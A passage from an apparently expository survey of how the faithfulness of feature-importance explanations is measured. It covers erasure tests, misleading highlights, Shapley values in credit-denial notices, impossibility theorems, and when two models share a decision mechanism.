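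### Inputs unlike anything in training

A more familiar problem with erasure is that a review with half its words missing is unlike the model's training text, so the model's reaction to it may reveal little about how it handled the original. Hooker and colleagues objected that if performance falls, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a given trained model there is no such ambiguity. Replacing some features changed the model's output. A model familiar with the altered input would have been trained differently, so it would be a different model. This reply is correct if the claim is only that the output falls when a mask symbol replaces a word. But Hase and colleagues think that readers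 expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, and that erasure can violate this expectation. They imagine a sentiment classifier trained on single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, which never appeared in training. The output for that input depends largely on the random initial weights and the designer's settings, yet it is used to compute every word's importance score.

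One remedy is to delete the supposedly important features from the training data and retrain the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) objects that this takes a lot of computation and measures a different model from the one in use. Redundant features are also a problem, because a review classifier retrained without "boring" can learn to rely on "tedious", so "boring" will look unimportant even if the original model used it.

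Hase and colleagues instead expose the model to erased inputs during its original training. They add to each batch a copy of every input with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. Madsen and colleagues mask anything from none to all of the tokens in half of each batch, then run a statistical test for whether the masked inputs are still out of distribution for the model. They acknowledge that such a test can never prove that inputs are in distribution. Both methods seem sound, but they require control of the training, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use them.

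Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a softer erasure that blanks out part of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance score. They judge a measure by how often it rates an explainer's scores above random ones. Soft erasure raised this rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. A rate of 0.529 is still modest, and the comparison assumes that explainers are more faithful than random scores, which is part of what needs testing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that such measures can be unfair to some explainers, because different lists of scores blank out different amounts of information, and proposes a correction. Unfamiliar inputs also make cheating possible, and *Goodhart's Law Applies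 to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives concrete methods for inflating removal-based scores.

None of these remedies would make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree. Even if the film-review classifier's developers trained it on all eight possible inputs, the two measures would still give opposite words the higher score.

### Highlights that are faithful and still mislead

Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" when they communicate something other than what people expect. The term comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). In that paper, Jacovi and Goldberg criticize faithfulness as a "vague and incomplete" requirement, basing their criticism on models that many researchers considered faithful by construction.

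In a select-then-predict model, a selector marks some words of the input, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The marked words, called the highlight, serve as the explanation. Because the predictor never receives the other words, researchers accepted such highlights as faithful. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, did not compute comprehensiveness or sufficiency for these models.

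However, the selector reads the whole text and can decide the answer before the predictor sees anything. It might mark words near the beginning of positive reviews and words near the end of negative ones. The predictor could then ignore the words and infer the answer from their positions. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a form its readers would not suspect. To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained another classifier to predict each model's decision from only the pattern of marked and unmarked positions.

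| Source of the highlights | SST-2 (film sentiment) | AG News (four topics) | IMDB (film sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Model by Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 |
| Model by Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 |

A further experiment used only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On AG News, these statistics predicted the decision 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 41% for the same statistics from the full text.

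Jacovi and Goldberg do not conclude that the predictors used these signals. The results have other possible explanations. For example, if negative reviews tend to put their complaints at the end, a selector that only picks out complaints will mark the end of those reviews, and the positions will predict the class even though the selector has not encoded it. FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, leaks least on the three data sets in the table, as expected if joint training encourages such encoding, but it does not leak least on every data set they tried. The experiments do establish that nothing in the design prevents a Trojan.

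A highlight can also mislead without containing a hidden code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran", which is correlated with negative reviews in the training data. The developers have trained the selector to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". That word was sufficient for the predictor's answer, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would have reversed the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

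"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" lists several ways people might interpret a highlight. They might take it as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen after the decision to support it. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither if its selector is trained on the task. The paper proposes requiring aligned faithfulness, which means that the explanation accurately describes the steps that led to the decision and the model behaves the way people infer from seeing those steps.

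Human expectations now determine what the explanation claims, but whether the claim is true still depends on the model. So alignment is different from plausibility, which the same two researchers had wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. A highlight on "Iran" would be aligned and faithful, though it would be an unconvincing reason for a negative verdict. However, readers differ, as Hase and colleagues note, so there may be no single expectation to align with.

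Jacovi and Goldberg's solution reverses the order of the steps. The model first classifies the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the decision, and a final check tests whether the model gives the same answer for those words alone. This check is a pass-or-fail version of sufficiency. If the film-review classifier calls a review negative whenever s exceeds 0.5, "boring" passes because it scores 0.7 alone, and "overlong" fails because it scores 0.4. "Tedious" also passes, and the check does not show that the prediction depended on either "boring" or "tedious". Jacovi and Goldberg think that researchers have never specified a decision process in which heat-map scores would play a part. They suggest reading the scores as claims about which of two features is more important, or reducing heat maps to highlights.

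### Completing one requirement in different ways

Shanklin and colleagues write the three choices behind each measure as a distribution ν of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule ℓ for assessing the model's response to each one, and a method 𝒜 for combining the assessments. The faithfulness of an explanation e is then

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω; s)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

They rewrote eight published measures in this form, including the three defined above.

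| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in favor of the explanation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | a large drop in the output | mean |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | a high output | mean |
| Infidelity | random perturbations | a small squared error in the predicted drop | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of a fixed size replaced | larger drops where the scores add up to more | Pearson correlation |

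Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. All eight compare what the explanation claims with the model's outputs, but the general requirement of accuracy does not specify what the explanation claims. Because the measures share this standard, the paper rejects the idea that they express rival concepts of faithfulness, in the way that people can hold different concepts of fairness. Imperfect measurement cannot explain the disagreement for the film-review classifier either, since every number there is exact. In their view, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two ways of completing one incomplete requirement, and neither is a mistaken account of faithfulness.

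The agreement among the eight measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the notation can only express measures based on the model's outputs. It cannot express the view that a faithful explanation must match the internal computation, which is a rival account of the mechanism itself. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that such rival accounts are possible and limit their conclusion to the measures in their scope. Their other argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on the notation. Only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and neither a highlight nor a list of scores states one, so something outside the explanation has to provide it.

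### Reasons for refusing credit

They look for that outside source in American credit-denial notices. The duty to name the "principal reasons" dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a 2026 revision of the regulation kept it. The official interpretation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use any particular method for choosing the reasons. One of its example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark.

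The procedure from Wells Fargo researchers starts with a reference profile, an applicant whom the lender would approve. It groups the input features into factors applicants can understand, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and the reference score among those factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

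Shanklin and colleagues give good reasons for one part of this procedure. The lender uses the notice to explain why it refused an application instead of approving it, and partly to help applicants improve. Both purposes favor a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a profile, although the researchers' illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every predictor.

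The setting does not determine how to treat factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley shares are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. However, correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

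Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank this notice differently too. Late payments and inquiries by themselves account for 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair, so the notice scores highest on sufficiency. But replacing both lowers the log-odds by only 5.5, while replacing late payments and credit use lowers them by 7, so a notice that names late payments and credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness.

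Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. The same problem arose with "boring" and "tedious". Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open and ask lenders to justify whichever ranking they use. The legal text probably goes no further, but the aim of helping applicants find errors gives little support to the Shapley shares. Their main rationale is to avoid counting a joint effect twice, and applicants don't need shares that add up in order to find an error.

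### What complete and linear scores cannot show

Even when the claim is definite, the scores may be unable to support it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for explainers that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An explainer is linear here if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

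Three functions of a single feature show the idea. Take x = 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the score to be f(2) − f(0) = 1 for all three functions. Increasing x slightly would raise the output of the first function, leave the second unchanged and lower the third, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone which will happen. Sundararajan and colleagues used the second function to argue for Integrated Gradients, but its gradient of zero is the right score for anyone who wants to know what a small change would do.

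The theorem generalises this. Choose any two ways in which the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule that decides between them from the scores alone. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models of the first kind, and sensitivity its worst-case chance for models of the second kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality in the bound. For any behavior near the input and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both by bending the function between the input's neighborhood and the baseline. The proof therefore needs a baseline outside that neighborhood and a class of models flexible enough to bend this way, such as ordinary neural networks. The theorem does not hold for linear models, which most explainers describe correctly.

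A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that nonetheless treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the scores usually work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of five tabular and three image data sets. They checked whether the scores showed in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is easier to dismiss than the tabular one, because it may partly reflect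 treating each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know what happens when one pixel changes.

SHAP's scores are still correct as shares of the difference from the baseline despite the theorem, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful influence from ten pixels of a watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

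A lender's question usually takes less computation to answer. To find which single correction would help an applicant most, the lender can rerun its own scoring model once for each factor. Correcting one factor at a time won't reveal penalties that apply when either of two factors is bad, but the lender can also test pairs, and 20 factors form only 190 pairs.

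## Deciding when two decision mechanisms are the same

A lender can rerun its own scoring model without defining "decision mechanism", but a consistency test requires a definition, because two lists of feature-importance scores have to agree only if the mechanism behind them is the same. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but most of what they write about it fits one of three accounts.

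### Three accounts of the mechanism

On the all-inputs account, the mechanism is the model's input-output function over every input it can accept, including inputs that nobody will ever give it. The realistic-inputs account restricts the function to inputs that could come from the data. On the algorithm account, the mechanism is the series of steps from input to output.

| Account | Two models share a mechanism if | Requirement on the scores |
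|---|---|---|
| All inputs | they return the same output for every possible input | equal functions get equal scores, and a feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Realistic inputs | they return the same output for every input the data could contain | models that agree on the data get equal scores, whatever they do elsewhere |
| Algorithm | they go through the same steps | models with the same steps get equal scores, but models with the same function need not |

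Two models that carry out identical steps return identical outputs for every input, and therefore for every realistic one, but the reverse does not hold. The consistency requirement is therefore strictest under the realistic-inputs account, which counts the most pairs of models as sharing a mechanism, and most lenient under the algorithm account, which counts the fewest. Jacovi and Goldberg's Model Assumption equates the same predictions with the same reasoning, but it does not specify which inputs the predictions must match on.

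### Two models and two equal features

Suppose a data set records every applicant's income twice, as x₁ and x₂, so the two features are always equal. One model returns x₁ and another returns x₂. The models would give the same output for any applicant, so they share a mechanism on the realistic-inputs account. They have different mechanisms on the all-inputs account, because for the input (1, 0) the first returns 1 and the second returns 0. They also have different mechanisms on the algorithm account, if reading a different column counts as a different step.

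The gradient is (1, 0) for the model that returns x₁ and (0, 1) for the model that returns x₂. Under the all-inputs account, both lists are accurate and need not agree. Under the realistic-inputs account they should agree, but their correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. A tester who reports this as a failure of the gradient is assuming the realistic-inputs account.

Shapley values can follow either account, depending on how the unknown features are filled in. They are computed from v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features from the data regardless of the known ones, while conditional Shapley values draw only combinations that fit the known ones. Suppose each income is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and take the input (1, 1).

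| Version | Model | v(nothing) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | returns x₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Interventional | returns x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1/2) |
| Conditional | either | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

Interventional values differ between the two models, as the gradients do. Conditional values are the same for both, because knowing either income reveals the other. (Ding and Koehn's measure cannot be used to detect this agreement, since the Pearson correlation is undefined for lists whose entries are all equal.) Projecting each gradient onto the line x₁ = x₂, where all the data lie, similarly makes both gradients equal to (1/2, 1/2).

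### Whether unrealistic inputs should count

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version should have been the definition. They use almost the same example, a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. They say x₂ should therefore score zero, but the conditional version gives it 1/4. They treat the model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output. However the two incomes are related in the world, one can change the value of one input and leave the other alone, and in their view the scores should describe how the output responds.

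Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. Like critics of erasure, they object to testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, and they call the resulting scores a case of garbage in, garbage out. They also warn that one can rewrite a model to infer an applicant's sex from other features instead of reading it directly. The interventional score for sex then drops to zero, although the predictions on the data are as biased as before. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland also defend the conditional version, at least for risk management, because interventional values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

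In one experiment, Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of a single hidden value. In 1% of the points, the first five features reflected the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found these points with 100% accuracy. The interventional scores failed to rank the five deviant features highest for a quarter of the outliers when noise was low and for two-thirds when it was higher. The conditional scores made far fewer errors.

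This result is weaker than it looks. The experiment defines the correct answer as the reason the point is unusual in the data. The interventional calculation mixes features from different points, which creates new outliers, and the detector flags them. So the interventional scores may describe the detector accurately on inputs that Frye and colleagues think should not count, and the dispute is about whether they should.

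Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they support each option with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-scored features to their average values, one feature at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional scores to pick the features. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional scores identified more of the 40 than interventional scores did.

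The loan result follows from arithmetic. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the mean. The log-odds fall by exactly this amount when the feature moves to its mean, so no other ranking could have done better. The gene result is more informative, but about biology rather than the model. A biologist wants to know which genes affect the response and would be equally happy with any other model that predicted it. Chen and colleagues themselves prefer the interventional version for most work that aims to explain the model itself.

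The all-inputs account therefore seems the better default for judging faithfulness. In another example from the same paper, the conditional version assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it as an input. This is useful for detecting proxies for a sensitive feature, but it is an odd description of how the model reached its prediction.

The realistic-inputs account also makes the mechanism depend on where people use the model. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) accept a similar consequence for their own measures of faithfulness, which are probabilities over the inputs a model will receive. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recognizer could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. If mechanisms depended on the data like this, the model that returns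 x₁ and the model that returns x₂ would stop sharing a mechanism as soon as a clerk entered two different incomes for the same person, although neither model had changed.

Under the all-inputs account, two networks that gave the same output for every photograph ever taken would still have different mechanisms if their outputs differed on one image of random noise. Hardly any two separately trained networks would share a mechanism, so a tester would have few pairs of models to compare.

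### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the all-inputs account into a formal requirement. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, an explainer must give two networks identical scores if they return equal outputs for all inputs, however different they are inside. The scores divide credit for an output among the input features, and this idea doesn't involve the implementation. Training can also produce different weights for the same function depending on its initial weights, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to reflect those differences.

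All the explainers in the earlier comparison satisfy the axiom, apart from sampling noise, because they use only the function's outputs or derivatives. DeepLIFT, an explainer that passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, violates it. Take two programs whose inputs are never negative:

A: max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)

B: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

Programs A and B return the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1), that output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives contributions of (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. In A, the value inside the brackets rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In B, the inner maximum rises from 0 to 2, subtracting x₂ lowers the result by 1, and the outer maximum has no effect. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both programs.

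The all-inputs account implies that DeepLIFT is wrong about at least one of the programs. The algorithm account allows the scores to differ, since B contains a step that A does not. But a difference in scores is not evidence that either set of scores describes its program correctly.

An explainer that satisfies the axiom gives the same scores for any two algorithms that compute the same function, such as the two programs for x₁ · x₂. Janzing and colleagues remark that the axiom is pointless if it is taken to be about functions, because then there is only one function to score. But if the decision mechanism is the algorithm, the axiom guarantees that the scores leave out part of the mechanism.

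The axiom also limits what model consistency tests can find. Reordering a network's hidden units preserves the mechanism on all three accounts, so it is a safe change to test with. But any explainer that depends only on the function, such as gradients or Integrated Gradients, passes such a test automatically. These explainers can fail only if the tester changes the function for at least one input, and on the all-inputs account this changes the mechanism.

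### When two algorithms are the same

The algorithm account is probably closest to what people mean by how a model reached its prediction. But it needs a rule for deciding when two series of steps are the same algorithm, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule can capture the ordinary notion. One of its examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. For 21 and 6, division leaves a remainder of 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves nothing, so the answer is 3. Subtraction reduces 21 to 15, 9 and 3, and then reduces 6 to 3. Mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but a child who has not learned to divide can carry out only the subtraction version.

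Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs are the same algorithm depends on one's purpose. A large difference in memory use might make them different algorithms for someone who programs phones, but not for someone with a bigger computer. Small changes can also add up. Quicksort, a sorting method, splits a list around a chosen element called the pivot, and some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot. Using the median of five instead hardly makes a new algorithm, and neither does going from five to seven. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually finds the median of the entire list, which is practically as hard as sorting it. Similarly, a tester who makes many small, apparently harmless changes to a network could end up with a different mechanism.

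A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), defines a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no test. The distance is based on chains of transformations that preserve what the programs compute. It would suit a graded notion of faithfulness, but a tester would still have to decide how large a distance is acceptable.

The same disputes arise over neural networks, even when researchers can inspect every weight. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. They concluded that different networks had learned different algorithms. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the Clock algorithm adds the two angles, while the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and determines which slice of the circle it lies in.

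On an ordinary clock, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both make 8. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it a score of |cos(π(a − b)/12)|, which is 1 for 4 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, where all the slices meet. Trained networks combine several circles with the numbers in different orders, so one circle can make up for another's errors.

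Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart partly by their gradients. The gradients with respect to the two numbers had an average similarity of 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network. The two networks choose the same answers but give the possible answers different scores, so they do not compute quite the same function. The gradients depend on those scores, so the difference in gradients does not contradict implementation invariance. Even the all-inputs account must therefore specify whether the output is the final answer or the scores.

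Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the conclusion that there are two algorithms. They analyzed whole groups of neurons, instead of single ones, in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the layer where the Clock and Pizza networks should start to differ, both arranged the inputs in the same disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (a way to reconstruct a number from its remainders), but acknowledges low-level differences between the networks. The networks may share an early representation and use it differently later, in which case the researchers disagree partly about how detailed the comparison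 should be.

### Several algorithms in one network

Comparing the algorithms of two networks also assumes that each network has only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

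Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and required the two outputs to agree every time. This search found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

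These numbers probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. XOR also has only four different inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so there are few cases in which a wrong algorithm could fail. Even with both caveats, two different algorithms fit one network perfectly.

Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect leveled off after four gates.

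*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, one can map any network to any algorithm if the mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps may be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids the problem but makes their conclusions about the algorithm depend on an assumption about how networks store information.

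Méloux and colleagues note that, from a pragmatic point of view, an explanation need not be unique. Two explanations may both be good enough if they predict what the network will do and show how to change it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A unique explanation requires stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit did not produce one in these experiments, so Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to justify leaving out the rest of the network, or to pass several kinds of test.

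The pragmatic view is reasonable for someone studying a single network, but it does not help compare two. If algorithms P and Q both fit one network, and Q and R both fit another, a researcher could report that the networks share an algorithm or that they have different ones, depending on which explanations the researcher found. The algorithm account can do without unique explanations only if researchers compare all the algorithms that fit one network with all those that fit the other.

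### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a comparison of this kind. They consider two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test does not need to identify either algorithm. It makes variants of each network that should keep its algorithm, and then compares the networks' internal activity. If a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, the two probably share an algorithm. The measure is

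congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each of the n rounds has two comparisons, one for each network, and s counts the comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Congruity is 0 if this happens every time (s = 2n) and 1 if it happens half the time (s = n), as with a coin toss.

To check the measure against a known answer, Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result. The other two count to detect duplicates, since a list of ten such numbers without duplicates must contain them all. They implemented each algorithm as a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Average congruity was 0.43 within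 the sorting family but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

This result is encouraging because the models compute nearly the same function, so we could tell little about which family a model belongs to from its answers alone. The intermediate value of 0.43 also makes sense, since the sorting algorithms share an approach but differ in detail.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, who must be Mary. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

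The method still needs someone to judge which changes preserve a mechanism. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had identified, assuming that this leaves the algorithm intact. Méloux and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that assumption, because a component outside one perfect circuit may belong to another. The permutation experiment is stronger evidence for the measure, because the procedure used to generate its variants forced them to keep their algorithm. If the measure is reliable, people testing explainers could use it as evidence that two models share a mechanism, without relying on the scores being tested.

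### Evidence from behavior alone

Most users of a commercial language model cannot inspect its internals, so they can judge its explanations only by its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* accepts such evidence. In its experiments with 18 language models, reading a model's own written explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the errors observers made in predicting its answers to related questions.

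In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests based only on outputs measure self-consistency. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal pathways that happen to agree. They concede that access to the internals would not settle whether an explanation is faithful, because it is unclear how far the two pathways may differ before it stops being faithful.

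A result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports their objection. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, observers still gained about nine-tenths as much. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but most of the benefit evidently does not require access to the process that produced the answer.

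The related questions in the main experiments came from real data sets, so the results apply mainly to the realistic-inputs account. A test like this would not detect an explanation that attributes the output to the wrong one of two equal features. If an observer believed that the model returning x₂ returns x₁, they would still predict its output correctly for every applicant whose two recorded incomes matched.

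## A full consistency test on language models

In 2021, Ding and Koehn applied their working definition of faithfulness to language models without defining what a decision mechanism is. They ran an input test and a model test on the same models and explainers, and tested plausibility separately. The models are now out of date, but the procedure is still worth studying, partly because its results are easy to misread.

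### The models and the probe

They trained three language models on a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The first was a 3-layer LSTM, which reads a text word by word and carries a memory from each word to the next. The second was a 4-layer QRNN, which works in a similar way but does more of its computation in parallel. The third was a Transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, in which every position can draw directly on all the earlier ones. For each model they computed scores with vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad (30 noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients (100 steps from baseline to input).

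The choice of a next word depends on several things. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote". The plural form depends on "people", but the choice of "vote" over "sing" depends on "polling station", so it is unclear which should get the higher importance score. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer with a probe, a new layer that predicts only a tag, either the grammatical number of the next verb or the gender of the next pronoun. They trained the probe and kept all other weights fixed.

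This makes the scores easier to judge, but they now explain the choice of a tag instead of a word. The probe might read grammatical number from a part of the network's activity that the original final layer hardly used, so the results apply to the models with probes attached, and only by extension to the language models themselves.

### Four data sets and a plausibility test

| Data set | Tag | Text | Test cases |
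|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | number | natural sentences | 1,448 |
| Syneval | number | sentences from templates | 6,280 |
| CoNLL | gender | natural documents | 586 |
| Winobias | gender | sentences from templates | 1,000 |

Every test case contains at least one noun that could mislead the model. In Syneval's "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because of "consultant", but "parents" is closer. Winobias has sentences like "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where either a masculine or a feminine pronoun could follow, so Ding and Koehn chose the feminine tag as the expected one.

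In the plausibility test, cues are the nouns that match the expected tag, and attractors are the other nouns. When the model predicts the expected tag, the highest-scored cue must outscore the highest-scored attractor. When it predicts the other tag, the reverse must hold, so an explainer gets no credit for scoring a cue highest when the model is wrong.

The test still assumes that the model based its choice on a noun of the matching kind, and it does not check which one. In one PTB sentence, which begins "The fact that this happened two years ago", a smaller version of the Transformer correctly chose the singular. All three explainers picked "recovery", a later singular noun that is not the subject, as the most important cue. The model may have used that noun, or all three explainers may be wrong in the same way.

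### The two consistency tests

The input test swaps nouns, such as replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy", which Ding and Koehn assumed would preserve the mechanism. They used only the two template data sets because natural text is hard to alter safely. They found 24 suitable templates in Syneval and 254 in Winobias, and compared the first sentence from each template with the others. Syneval averages about 260 sentences per template and Winobias four, so the Syneval results depend heavily on 24 reference sentences.

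The model test compares each model with a distilled student that has fewer layers but the same width. The student LSTM has 2 layers instead of 3 (about 20% fewer parameters), the QRNN has 3 instead of 4 (about 12% fewer) and the Transformer has 4 instead of 16 (about 61% fewer). Since this test needs no altered text, Ding and Koehn ran it on all four data sets.

### What a correlation of 0.52 can hide

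Both tests compare two lists of scores, a and b, by their Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

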